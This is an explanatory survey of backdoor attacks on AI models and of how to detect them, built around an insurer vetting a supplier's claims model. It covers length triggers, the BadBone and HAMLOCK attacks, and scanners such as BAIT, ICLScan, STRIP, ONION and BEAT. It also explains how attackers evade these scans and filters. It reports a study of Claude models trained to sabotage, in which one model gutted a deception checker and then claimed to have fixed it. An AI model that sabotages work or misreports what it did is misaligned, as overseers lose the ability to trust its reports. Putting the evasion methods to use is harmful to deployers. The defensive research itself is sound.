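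The researchers do not claim that their backdoor is undetectable. A tester who suspects that length is the trigger can write the same request at many lengths and look for an abrupt change in the answers. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* suggests comparing answers at 500 and 5,000 tokens. This would catch a threshold between those lengths but could miss a trigger that fires only within a narrow band. Smaller steps are less likely to miss it, and because the leak rate rises gradually around 64 tokens, a test need not hit the exact length.

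A length trigger would also be awkward for a fraudster to use against the insurer, because some honest claims would set it off by chance. If one in a thousand did, the model would wrongly favour about 1,000 honest claimants a day, and somebody might notice the losses. An attacker can avoid this by making the trigger require both a certain length and a rare word. Wen and colleagues built such a backdoor, and a test that varied only the length would not find it.

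### A backdoor that needs the buyer's adaptation

Testing a base model before adapting it can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor already works. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) made one that works only after the buyer has adapted the model by visual prompt learning. Visual prompt learning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels, placed around every image, to make the model perform a new task. The attacker simulates this adaptation in advance and trains the base model to respond to the trigger only when such a border is present.

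The experiments used three image models and three tasks. After a model called ResNet50 was adapted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a white square made it output the attacker's label 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Before adaptation, the square produced the attacker's label 0.10% of the time on a model's original task, the same as for a clean model and about what chance would give with 1,000 classes.

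The tampering lowered ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.15% to about 72%, which a buyer who knew the published figure for this common model could have noticed. But on the buyer's own task, the backdoored ResNet50 reached 91.04% after adaptation, compared with 51.58% for the clean one, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures. A buyer who chose between the two by accuracy on the new task would have picked the backdoored model.

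Three of the six defences in the study look for backdoored models, and the researchers tested them on six such models. Neural Cleanse reconstructs, for each label, a small pattern that makes the model output that label, and raises an alarm if one label's pattern is abnormal. All six models scored between 1.03 and 1.45, well below the alarm threshold of 2. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and measures the effect, also flagged none of the six. MNTD uses classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. Between 98% and 100% of these classifiers flagged the two models of one design, BiT, but only 2% to 40% flagged the other four.

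Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor being dormant during the scans, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats this explanation. It does not fit the experiment well, because the researchers ran these three detectors on models they had already adapted. Only the trigger was missing, as with any ordinary backdoor, so it is unclear why Neural Cleanse and ABS failed. The result is worse for a buyer than the explanation implies, since scanning after adaptation would not have solved the problem.

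The other three defences try to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. NAD retrains the model on clean data, but the attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.10% of the time afterwards. CLP stopped the attack on the one model tested, but accuracy on the buyer's task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and cut accuracy to 13.94%.

The attacker has to know roughly what the buyer will use the model for, and the buyer has to follow the attacker's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. When the researchers prepared the attack with photographs of faces and then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time. But the model's accuracy was only 11.50%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so no buyer would have deployed it.

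### A backdoor split between model and chip

HAMLOCK splits the backdoor between an image model and the chip that runs it. Amgain and colleagues altered one to three of the model's neurons to produce unusually high values when a small square appears in the picture. The model on its own still classifies the picture correctly. A circuit hidden in the chip monitors those neurons, and when their values are high enough, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's label until it is the highest.

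On four image datasets, the altered models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of triggered pictures when they ran without the malicious circuits. With the circuits, the one-neuron version gave that label to 100% of triggered pictures and the three-neuron version to 93% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. Retraining did little to stop the attack, because without the circuits the model already labels triggered pictures correctly, which leaves no error to correct.

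The HAMLOCK paper compares its attack with an older backdoor that lies wholly in the weights. Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged neither attack, so their results are little help in judging the effect of moving part of the attack into hardware. Detectors that examine individual images give a more useful comparison. The figures below are ROC-AUC scores, with ranges across models and image datasets.

| Detector | What it uses | HAMLOCK, model alone | HAMLOCK, with the chip | Older backdoor |
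|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | The model's internals | 0.47–0.50 | Not run | 0.98–1.00 |
| TED | The model's internals | 0.47–0.51 | Not run | 0.89–0.99 |
| STRIP | Inputs and outputs | 0.47–0.60 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.48–0.63 |
| BBCAL | Inputs and outputs | 0.49–0.58 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.40–0.50 |

IBD-PSC and TED detected the older backdoor almost every time but did no better than chance on HAMLOCK. However, they were tested on the model without the chip, where a triggered picture gets the right label and there is no attack in progress to detect. Amgain and colleagues argue that an owner could not practically inspect the weights once they are inside the device, which would also rule out comparing them with the originals.

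STRIP and BBCAL need only inputs and outputs, so the researchers could run them on the complete system while the attack was working. Both performed near chance, but they did so on the older backdoor too. Their failure on both attacks is the table's main lesson for the insurer, which also has access only to inputs and outputs.

The evidence on the hardware is thinner because Amgain and colleagues neither made a chip nor ran any hardware tests. They generated the circuits with commercial design software and estimated that these would add at most 0.1% to a chip's area and 3.4% to its power use. They argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide such small differences. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security in *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that an effective defence could combine inspecting the finished silicon with monitoring the model's internal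 behaviour in operation. An owner who can only query the model cannot inspect the silicon or monitor that internal behaviour.

Testing the finished device instead of the model file covers both halves of the backdoor. But the chip could include a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until the model has processed a set number of inputs. If the test uses fewer inputs than that, the trigger would have no effect even if the tester guessed it.

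### Backdoors outside the laboratory

All the attacks above are laboratory work. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, and Souly and colleagues stress that they did not carry out a complete poisoning attack. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on deep-learning chips have not been widely observed in practice, but they point to documented backdoors in other hardware, including military-grade programmable chips and modules that control how a computer starts up. They also cite reports of malicious files on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, but these files contained harmful code, which is easier to detect than a behaviour hidden in weights.

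The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because a successful one looks like an ordinary mistake. If the insurer's auditors found that the model had paid a claim for a scratched door that it should have refused, they would probably record an error and move on, since a model that handles a million claims a day makes many of them. They would have reason to suspect a trigger only if several such claims had something in common, and a careful fraudster might use the trigger just once.

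## Searching for a hidden trigger by query before deployment

Before signing the contract, the insurer can send the supplier's model as many test claims as it likes. If the model contains a trigger, the chance of finding it depends on how the insurer chooses those claims.

### Why random testing misses a trigger

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failure in *n* random tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*, which gives the earlier bound of about 0.0003 for 10,000 faultless claims. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. To lower the bound to one in a million, the insurer would need three million faultless answers, or three days' worth of claims.

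The bound holds only for claims like those in the test, so a model can pass a test of any size if its trigger is a phrase that no honest claimant ever writes.

The insurer could send random phrases instead. Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, such sequences, so a million distinct guesses would have a one in 125 million chance of including the right one. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every sequence would take almost 4,000 years. The insurer could also put many phrases into each query. A random text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, but a million such texts would still have less than one chance in 100,000 of containing the trigger.

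The odds improve if the trigger also fires on near matches. If any two of the three tokens are enough, about 150,000 sequences work, and a million guesses have a 0.12% chance of hitting one. If each position accepts any of 100 similar words, a million sequences work and the chance is 0.8%. But the tester can't rely on near matches, since the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly behaved normally when a phrase only resembled the trigger. A one-token trigger would be easy to find, because 50,000 queries cover the whole vocabulary.

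Guessing works better when the insurer has some idea of what the trigger looks like. A good trigger works on almost any input, so each candidate needs very few queries. The insurer could paste a white square into three photographs that the model has refused. If the square were a trigger that worked 90% of the time, independently on each photograph, the chance of three more refusals would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. At three queries per candidate, a million queries would cover more than 300,000 marks. With a fixed number of queries, it is better to test many candidates on a few photographs each than to test fewer candidates more thoroughly.

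Some words change a model's answer for good reasons, so a changed answer does not prove a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model that rates reviews towards "positive", and recommends excluding such words from the search. The insurer would also have to exclude phrases like "police report attached".

Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, calculates a trigger for a chosen output instead of guessing one. It requires the model's weights because it uses gradients. It suits image classifiers, which have a limited set of labels to try. Language models are harder to search because they can output any text and because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually.

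*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five inversion methods to language models and searched for the trigger and the output together. Even with access to gradients, the methods averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.61, little better than chance. In one example, four methods stopped improving at an error of about 4.5, while the true trigger and output would have given 0.1. The scanners described next look for a side effect of the backdoor instead of the trigger.

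### BAIT: reconstructing the planted output

Suppose the insurer is also considering a language model that reads each claim and writes a recommendation for the human assessors. A fraudster at the supplier has trained it to write "This claim is fully documented and should be paid today" whenever a claim contains a secret phrase. Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, would try to recover that sentence without knowing the phrase.

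A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Training on poisoned examples ties the planted sentence to the trigger, but it also ties each word of the sentence to the next. Shen and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions, using Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, *ε* is the share of training examples that contain the trigger, *a* is the share of those whose answer begins with the first words of the planted text, and *b* is the share of ordinary examples whose answer begins the same way. Once an answer has begun with those words, the probability that it belongs to a poisoned example is

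*εa* / [*εa* + (1 − *ε*)*b*]

If *ε* is 1%, *a* is 1 and *b* is one in 10,000, this probability is 99%. A model that has learned these proportions will complete the planted sentence even without the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect they call "sequence lock", in which the model's confidence in the planted text is abnormally high and consistent.

The tester needs about 20 harmless prompts and access to the probabilities of the next token. The scan then has five steps:

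1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the probabilities of the next token over all the prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token. In between, take the five most probable tokens, look one step further ahead, and keep the one with the most probable continuation.
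4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, and average the probabilities along the way.
5. Repeat this for every starting token, and flag the model if the highest average exceeds 0.9.

If the output starts with "Click", a clean model continues differently after a question about national parks than after one about children's meals, while a backdoored model may write the same malicious link after both. The search is manageable because the scan only has to guess the first token. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 possible first tokens, compared with 32,000⁷ possible seven-token outputs.

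Looking ahead is necessary because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one poisoned model, the planted text was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most probable token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, scored 0.37 and missed the backdoor. BAIT looked one step ahead and chose "have", because "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17. With several hundred prompts, "have" would have been the most probable token after "We", at 0.68.

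Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. In the main comparison, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. A scan took 13 minutes on average and up to 95 minutes for the largest models, and larger vocabularies made it slower. The researchers also poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's public fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT scored all three above 0.99 and reconstructed two of the planted texts exactly, while three clean models scored far below the threshold.

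In their main experiments, the researchers poisoned 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning examples, and the simplified formula suggests that a smaller share would weaken the signal. Souly and colleagues' largest model had about 1.6 poisoned documents per million in its training data. With that value of *ε* and the same *a* and *b*, the probability falls from 99% to 1.6%. The planted words would then have to be much rarer in ordinary text for the effect to show. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors planted during fine-tuning, so their tests do not establish how BAIT would perform on one planted earlier.

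An attacker can also vary the planted text. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one output. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, although the trigger still worked about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. The researchers consider the weaker attack less harmful, but a trigger that works half the time would probably still be useful to a fraudster.

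An attacker can also evade the scan by scattering words from the planted text through ordinary answers in the training data, which teaches the model not to complete that text. This got a working backdoor past BAIT only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, and it reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by about a third.

BAIT cannot help with the insurer's claims sorter, because a single label contains no chain of words to reconstruct and "pay" is a common answer to honest claims. BAIT also missed the length triggers of Wen and colleagues. Insecure code is difficult for BAIT to reconstruct because a programmer can write the same flaw in many ways. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a query-only scan for the vulnerabilities themselves.

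### ICLScan: planting a second trigger

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ICLScan*, found that a model with a backdoor is unusually quick to learn a second one this way. They attribute this to the model already having learned to link an odd signal to a bad output.

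To scan the recommendation model, the insurer could write a prompt with 20 sample claims and recommendations. Eighteen of the recommendations would be correct. The other two samples would contain an invented word, such as "velbrook", and recommend paying a claim that deserves refusal. The insurer would then add a new claim that contains "velbrook" and deserves refusal, and see what the model recommends. A clean model should follow the majority of the examples and recommend refusal, while a backdoored one would more often recommend payment.

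According to Hasan and Hossain (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, the tester flags the model if the new trigger's success rate exceeds a threshold just below the share of backdoor examples in the prompt, which is 10% in the insurer's case. They report that the method needs only 10 to 20 queries.

If the insurer sends only 20 queries, two wrong recommendations are enough to flag the model. The scan will then falsely flag 1.7% of clean models that wrongly recommend payment 1% of the time, and 26% of those that do so 5% of the time. Before relying on the scan, the insurer should therefore run it on a comparable model that it trusts.

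Pang and colleagues report that ICLScan achieves near-perfect detection with almost no false alarms, whether the trigger is a word, a phrase, a sentence or a combination of parts. The next-best method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.62. ICLScan needs only the model's text output, so it works even when a supplier withholds probabilities.

However, the tester has to know what kind of output the attacker planted. The insurer can make a good guess, because a fraudster wants the model to recommend payment. The buyer of a general-purpose assistant would not know whether to look for advertising, insults or leaked passwords, and might have to run a separate scan for each. Hasan and Hossain add that ICLScan cannot detect a backdoor whose malicious output varies.

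### Self-feeding: returning a model's answers as prompts

Hasan and Hossain's own method aims to make a model write out its trigger. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. Each prompt is a new query, sent without the conversation history. The tester checks every answer for malicious content. The method requires only text, but the tester has to be able to recognise a malicious answer.

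The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of which carried a backdoor. A phrase such as "delete all files" made the model respond with the name of an attack type, which stood in for a harmful action. They started chains from 20 ordinary prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original.

| Model | Prompts that revealed the backdoor | False alarms on the clean version | Calculated chance of detection with ten prompts |
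|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 99.9% |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 98.7% |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 40.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 40.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

Self-feeding revealed a backdoor in five of the six models. It succeeded in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. Sending the same prompt ten times without feeding the answers back succeeded in only one combination, Mistral with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close to the planted triggers about stealing credentials.

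A low recall per prompt might not matter, since the tester can send many prompts and needs only one to succeed. If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance, the probability of detection after ten prompts would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)¹⁰ = 88%

After 20 prompts, the chance of at least one success would be almost 99%. But 19.2% is an average over six very different models, and a tester sends every prompt to the same one. The last column of the table applies the formula to each model's own rate, and the average of that column is 61%. If no prompt works on Gemma-3, that average can't rise above five in six, however many prompts the tester sends.

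Gemma-3's true rate may be above zero, since 20 attempts without a success are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. But a tester who saw only those 20 failures could not have told the backdoored Gemma-3 from the clean one. Hasan and Hossain make a similar calculation for each model and acknowledge that it does not test their theory, because they estimated the rates from the same results.

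The detection on Llama-3.2 is also doubtful. The check raised two false alarms on the clean version because it flagged the word "surveillance" in innocent text, such as a list of uses for image recognition. The single success on the backdoored version was in the same surveillance category and began with the prompt "What is AI?", so it may have been another innocent match. In that case, the method caught four models.

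The paper's explanation of why self-feeding works gives reason to doubt that it would work as well outside the experiment. In fine-tuning, a model learns what users write as well as how to answer. The loop puts the model's answer where a user's message belongs, so the model starts to write user messages itself, and 80% of the user messages in its training data were triggers. In one chain, Mistral began with a question about Python and then repeated bland offers of help for several steps. At step 8 it wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which activated the backdoor at step 9.

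Hasan and Hossain estimate that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the examples. They did not test their method at those rates and warn that it could be much less effective there. They found that chains of four steps would have caught the same five models with 60% fewer queries and no false alarms. But they chose that length after seeing where the successes and false alarms fell, so it needs testing on other models.

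Self-feeding takes at most 200 queries, so it is a quick first check on a model from a public repository. A pass is little evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.

### BlackMirror: checking image generators

A backdoor in an image generator may add something the user didn't request. A company that requests "a dog in a park" for an advertisement might get a dog beside a rival's product. Earlier detectors relied on the assumption that a trigger makes the generated pictures look alike. Newer attacks fix only part of the picture and let the rest vary, so the pictures as a whole look diverse.

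*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the picture with the request, object by object. The first stage lists the objects in each and sorts them into those that appear in both, only in the picture, or only in the request. A majority vote makes the list of objects in the picture more reliable. Objects in the last two groups are suspicious, but an image generator may also add a bench to a park or leave out a hat for harmless reasons. The second stage varies the prompt and checks whether the same deviation keeps returning, because harmless deviations should come and go while a planted object persists.

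Li and colleagues report that the method improved detection by more than 15% over earlier methods and reduced false positives by more than 30%. It needs no training and no access to the generator's internals.

BlackMirror can recognise a backdoor only when it is active. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the pictures will match the requests and BlackMirror will find no deviation. The buyer of an image generator therefore still has to guess the trigger, although an unrequested object in one picture can show which prompts to examine more closely.

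### An audit of models trained to sabotage

The scanners above look for traces of a planted output. Auditors can also test a model in many realistic situations and look for bad behaviour of any kind. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well this works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

They prepared five versions of a Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. The other two were benign. The trigger was a kind of work instead of a secret phrase, but it posed a similar problem for testers, who would see little wrong unless they tried the right tasks.

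An automated auditor, itself an AI agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. A human researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur and less than 50% suspicion of each benign model. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because random guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts. The researcher also found direct evidence in a transcript where a model had to repair a program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. The model removed the patterns that the program searched for, then reported that the program was fixed.

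The automated auditor's summary report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined the results. If 10 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The benign models also behaved erratically sometimes, which hid such a small difference. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

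A buyer can apply the same lesson without an AI auditor. If the insurer tests 10,000 claims and looks only at overall accuracy, three suspicious payments will hardly change the figure. If the insurer sorted the answers by how badly they fit the evidence, those three would be at the top, and it could read the worst ones first.

The audit was easier than a search for a well-hidden backdoor, because the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide their behaviour from auditors. Some stated their aim in private reasoning that the auditor could read. They also sabotaged some programming tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to detect, since it looks like honest mistakes. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until deployment.

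The auditor's 700 instructions covered the kind of work that activated the sabotage. A secret phrase would have added a different difficulty, because 700 instructions would almost certainly not contain an exact three-token trigger.

### Matching the method to the access and the suspicion

None of these scanners suits the insurer's claims sorter, which returns only a label. The insurer can try marks and phrases it thinks a fraudster might use, and read the most suspicious answers. But it cannot rule out a trigger it has not thought of, and for some backdoors there is a proof that no practical search by query would succeed.

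The insurer has more options for the recommendation model. ICLScan fits best if the supplier returns only text, because the insurer knows what a fraudster would want. If the supplier also returns probabilities, BAIT can search for a fixed sentence that the insurer has not thought of. If the insurer has the weights, it could use the scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The scanner extracts poisoned examples that the model has memorised and looks for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internals, without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

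| Access | What the tester suspects | Method | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or text | A trigger of a recognisable kind, such as a mark on a photograph | Many candidate triggers, each on a few inputs | Triggers outside the list of candidates |
| Text | A known type of malicious output with an unknown trigger | ICLScan | Other types of output, and outputs that change |
| Text | Heavy poisoning of a fine-tuned model from a public repository | Self-feeding | Realistic poisoning rates, which remain untested |
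| Text | Sabotage in a kind of work that the tester can imitate | Automated audit, with a person reading the worst transcripts | Models that hide their behaviour, and exact secret phrases |
| Code written by the model | Planted security flaws | A scan for vulnerabilities in the code | Harmful behaviour other than insecure code |
| Generated images | An object that the trigger adds or removes | BlackMirror | Triggers missing from the test prompts |
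| Text with token probabilities | One fixed malicious text | BAIT | Single labels, common answers and varied wording |
| Weights | Memorised poisoned examples with an unknown trigger and output | The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Backdoors whose training examples the model has not memorised |

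## Screening each request and response at run time

A fraudster has to include the trigger in a claim to use it, so a screen that examines every claim as it arrives doesn't have to guess the trigger, as a tester does before deployment. But the screen has to detect the trigger without knowing what it looks like, and with a million claims a day there is little time for each. Researchers have looked for four kinds of signal: odd text in the request, an unusual effect on the answer when the request is changed, reasons that don't fit the answer, and unusual certainty in the output.

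### Odd text in the request

Many text triggers are rare words such as "cf", which attackers choose because honest users never write them. Perplexity measures how out of place such a word is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σᵢ ln *qᵢ* )

where *qᵢ* is the probability of token number *i*. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Improbable tokens raise it.

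Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use perplexity to find a trigger and delete it before the text reaches the model. The suspicion score of each word is the fall in perplexity when that word is removed:

*fᵢ* = PPL(whole text) − PPL(text without word *i*)

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a claim reads "The van cf hit my door", "cf" has a probability of one in a million, every other word has a probability of 1 in 50, and deleting a word doesn't change the probabilities of its neighbours. The whole text has a perplexity of about 260. Deleting "cf" lowers it to 50, so "cf" scores 210. Deleting "van" raises it to 362, because "cf" then makes up a larger share of the text, so "van" scores −102. A threshold of 100 would remove only "cf".

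The method sends no extra queries to the deployed model. It computes perplexities with GPT-2, a small public language model, which runs once on the full text and once more for each word.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on two older kinds of text classifier with five attacks. On average, the attack success rate fell by 56 percentage points and accuracy on harmless text fell by 0.99 points. In one test on film reviews, ONION deleted the trigger word from 690 of 912 triggered reviews, and the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. The attack worked on all of the other 222 reviews. It also appeared to work on 18% of the reviews that had lost the trigger, but some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, since the model misjudged about 9% of clean reviews.

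ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of the harmless reviews, so an operator could not treat every deletion as a sign of an attack. Most of the deleted words were merely rare, and deleting them seldom changed the answer. But if accuracy fell by one percentage point, the insurer would get 10,000 more wrong answers a day.

A trigger made of ordinary words is harder to remove. When the attackers inserted a whole sentence into the film reviews, ONION reduced the success rate only from 100% to 76%. *RAP* (2021) explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, so none of its words stands out. In news articles, the same kind of trigger still worked 37% of the time after ONION was applied. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tested a more natural sentence about buying something from a store with friends. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, at least 98%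 of these attacks got past ONION in each of the five tasks on one of the two models tested.

An attacker can also use a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, without inserting anything. *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the statement that no politician has died from a virus becomes "The virus hath not killed a politician." In tests by Wang and colleagues, ONION caught between 0.8% and 20% of attacks with such triggers. Their set-up may have been unfavourable to ONION, because it also caught fewer than 4% of rare-word triggers on two of their three datasets, although it was designed to catch rare words.

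Peng and colleagues propose a different test of the text. They replace a random 10% of the words with plausible alternatives, repeat this many times, and measure how far the text's log probability falls on average:

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − (1/*N*) · Σᵢ log *p*(*x̃ᵢ*)

Here *x̃ᵢ* is the *i*th altered copy of the text *x*. The fall tends to be smaller for triggered texts than for clean ones, perhaps because the trigger has already made the text less natural, which leaves less room for a further fall. Peng and colleagues report that a detector based on this difference outperforms earlier detectors that also need neither clean examples nor the deployed model, and that it works on style triggers.

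Operators can also use perplexity filters against machine-made prompts. An attacker can run a search program to find a string of tokens that makes a chat model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The string often looks like gibberish, so an operator can reject any text whose overall perplexity is too high. With the probabilities from the example above, adding 20 gibberish tokens to a claim of 100 ordinary words raises its perplexity from 50 to 260. Adding only "cf" raises it to 55, so a filter on the whole text is poorly suited to one-word triggers. When Wang and colleagues tried such a filter on five kinds of backdoor trigger, its average detection rate ranged from 54% to 90% depending on the dataset, but it also flagged 15% to 63% of harmless inputs.

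An attacker can get past the filter by making the search favour fluent strings, or by wrapping the request in a readable template. The filter would also flag honest claims full of registration numbers, part codes and spelling mistakes, because they have high perplexity too.

### Answers that stay the same when the input changes

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers by exploiting the fact that a good trigger works on almost any input. If the insurer blends a photograph of a scratched door with one of a burnt-out car, the answer from a model without a backdoor should often change. A backdoored model will still answer "pay" if the first photograph carries a trigger that survives the blending.

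STRIP blends each incoming image with *N* clean images and sends all the blends to the model. The score is the average entropy of the answers:

*H* = −(1/*N*) · Σₙ Σᵢ *yₙᵢ* · log₂ *yₙᵢ*

where *yₙᵢ* is the probability of label *i* for blend *n*. If a blend gives "pay 0.99, refer 0.005, refuse 0.005", its entropy is about 0.09. If it gives "pay 0.5, refer 0.3, refuse 0.2", its entropy is about 1.49. STRIP raises an alarm when the average is too low. The operator can set the threshold using clean images alone, for example at the value that only 1% of them fall below.

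Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 100 blends per image. At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of them and missed 1.85% in the fifth, which used a small square on handwritten digits. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate clean from triggered images completely. Running those ten blends together took 6.1 milliseconds, on top of the 4.6 milliseconds the model needed for the original image.

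STRIP did much worse in later tests, performing near chance even on the ordinary backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison. Its success therefore depends heavily on the model and the trigger.

The claims sorter returns only a label, so the insurer would have to count labels instead of measuring entropy. Gao and colleagues show that this can work in principle. When they blended one triggered digit with 1,000 others, the model gave the attacker's label every time, but the labels for clean digits varied. Their datasets had at least ten labels, however, and the insurer's sorter has only three. Many honest photographs, such as one of a car crushed flat, might get "pay" in every blend, so the insurer would have to measure how often this happens before using the screen.

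A trigger can also be made to work only on some kinds of input. Gao and colleagues trained a model in which a mark changed the answer for seven kinds of object, including cats and dogs, but seldom for ships or trucks. They concede that STRIP is not effective against such triggers, because the mark no longer forces the same answer regardless of what the blend contains. For example, a fraudster at the supplier could make a white square work only on photographs of doors. An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model so that clean and triggered images have matching entropies, as *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes.

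Operators can alter a text request by paraphrasing it. One method translates the request into German and back, queries the model with both versions, and compares the answers. A trigger word often disappears in translation, and the answer then changes more than it should. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method, among others, on chat models. Its average detection rate ranged from 31% to 76% across the main groups of tests, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Triggers that survived the translation usually went undetected.

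### A harmful question joined to the request

BEAT, a method by Yi and colleagues, detects backdoors that switch off a chat model's safety training. A model with such a backdoor refuses a harmful request unless the request contains the trigger. When the trigger is present, the output varies with the request, so BEAT looks for the disappearance of refusals rather than a fixed sentence or label.

The operator first chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. Yi and colleagues selected theirs from ten candidates by checking which drew the most consistent answers. The screen then has four steps:

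1. Send the probe alone, collect ten answers, and keep only the first ten tokens of each. The operator does this once and stores the result.
2. When a user's request arrives, join it to the end of the probe and collect ten more short answers.
3. Convert all the answers into vectors with a small public language model, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers, and flag the request if it exceeds a threshold.

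The distance is the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other:

*D* = min Σᵢ Σⱼ *fᵢⱼ* · *dᵢⱼ*

Here *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between answer *i* to the probe alone and answer *j* to the probe with the request, and *fᵢⱼ* is the share of the answers that moves from *i* to *j*. Suppose, for simplicity, that all refusals lie at one point and all compliant answers at another, a distance of 1 away. If the model refuses the probe alone ten times out of ten, but only three times out of ten with the request attached, seven tenths of the answers have to move, so *D* is 0.7.

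A trigger causes this shift because the attacker trained it to work with any harmful request, and the operator has put it in the same prompt as the probe by joining the two texts. If the user's request contains no trigger, the model continues to refuse the probe, whether or not the user's request is harmful. The probe has to be harmful because the backdoor leaves answers to harmless questions almost unchanged.

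BEAT needs only text. Yi and colleagues tested it on backdoored versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with triggers that ranged from a single word to a long passage. The average ROC-AUC was 0.996, and at a false alarm rate of 5% BEAT caught all 100 triggered requests in every test. With 100 requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. A simpler version that compared only the first word of each answer averaged 0.991 in a smaller test, so the signal comes mostly from counting refusals. Collecting much more than ten tokens made detection worse, because the model's varied reasons for refusing added noise.

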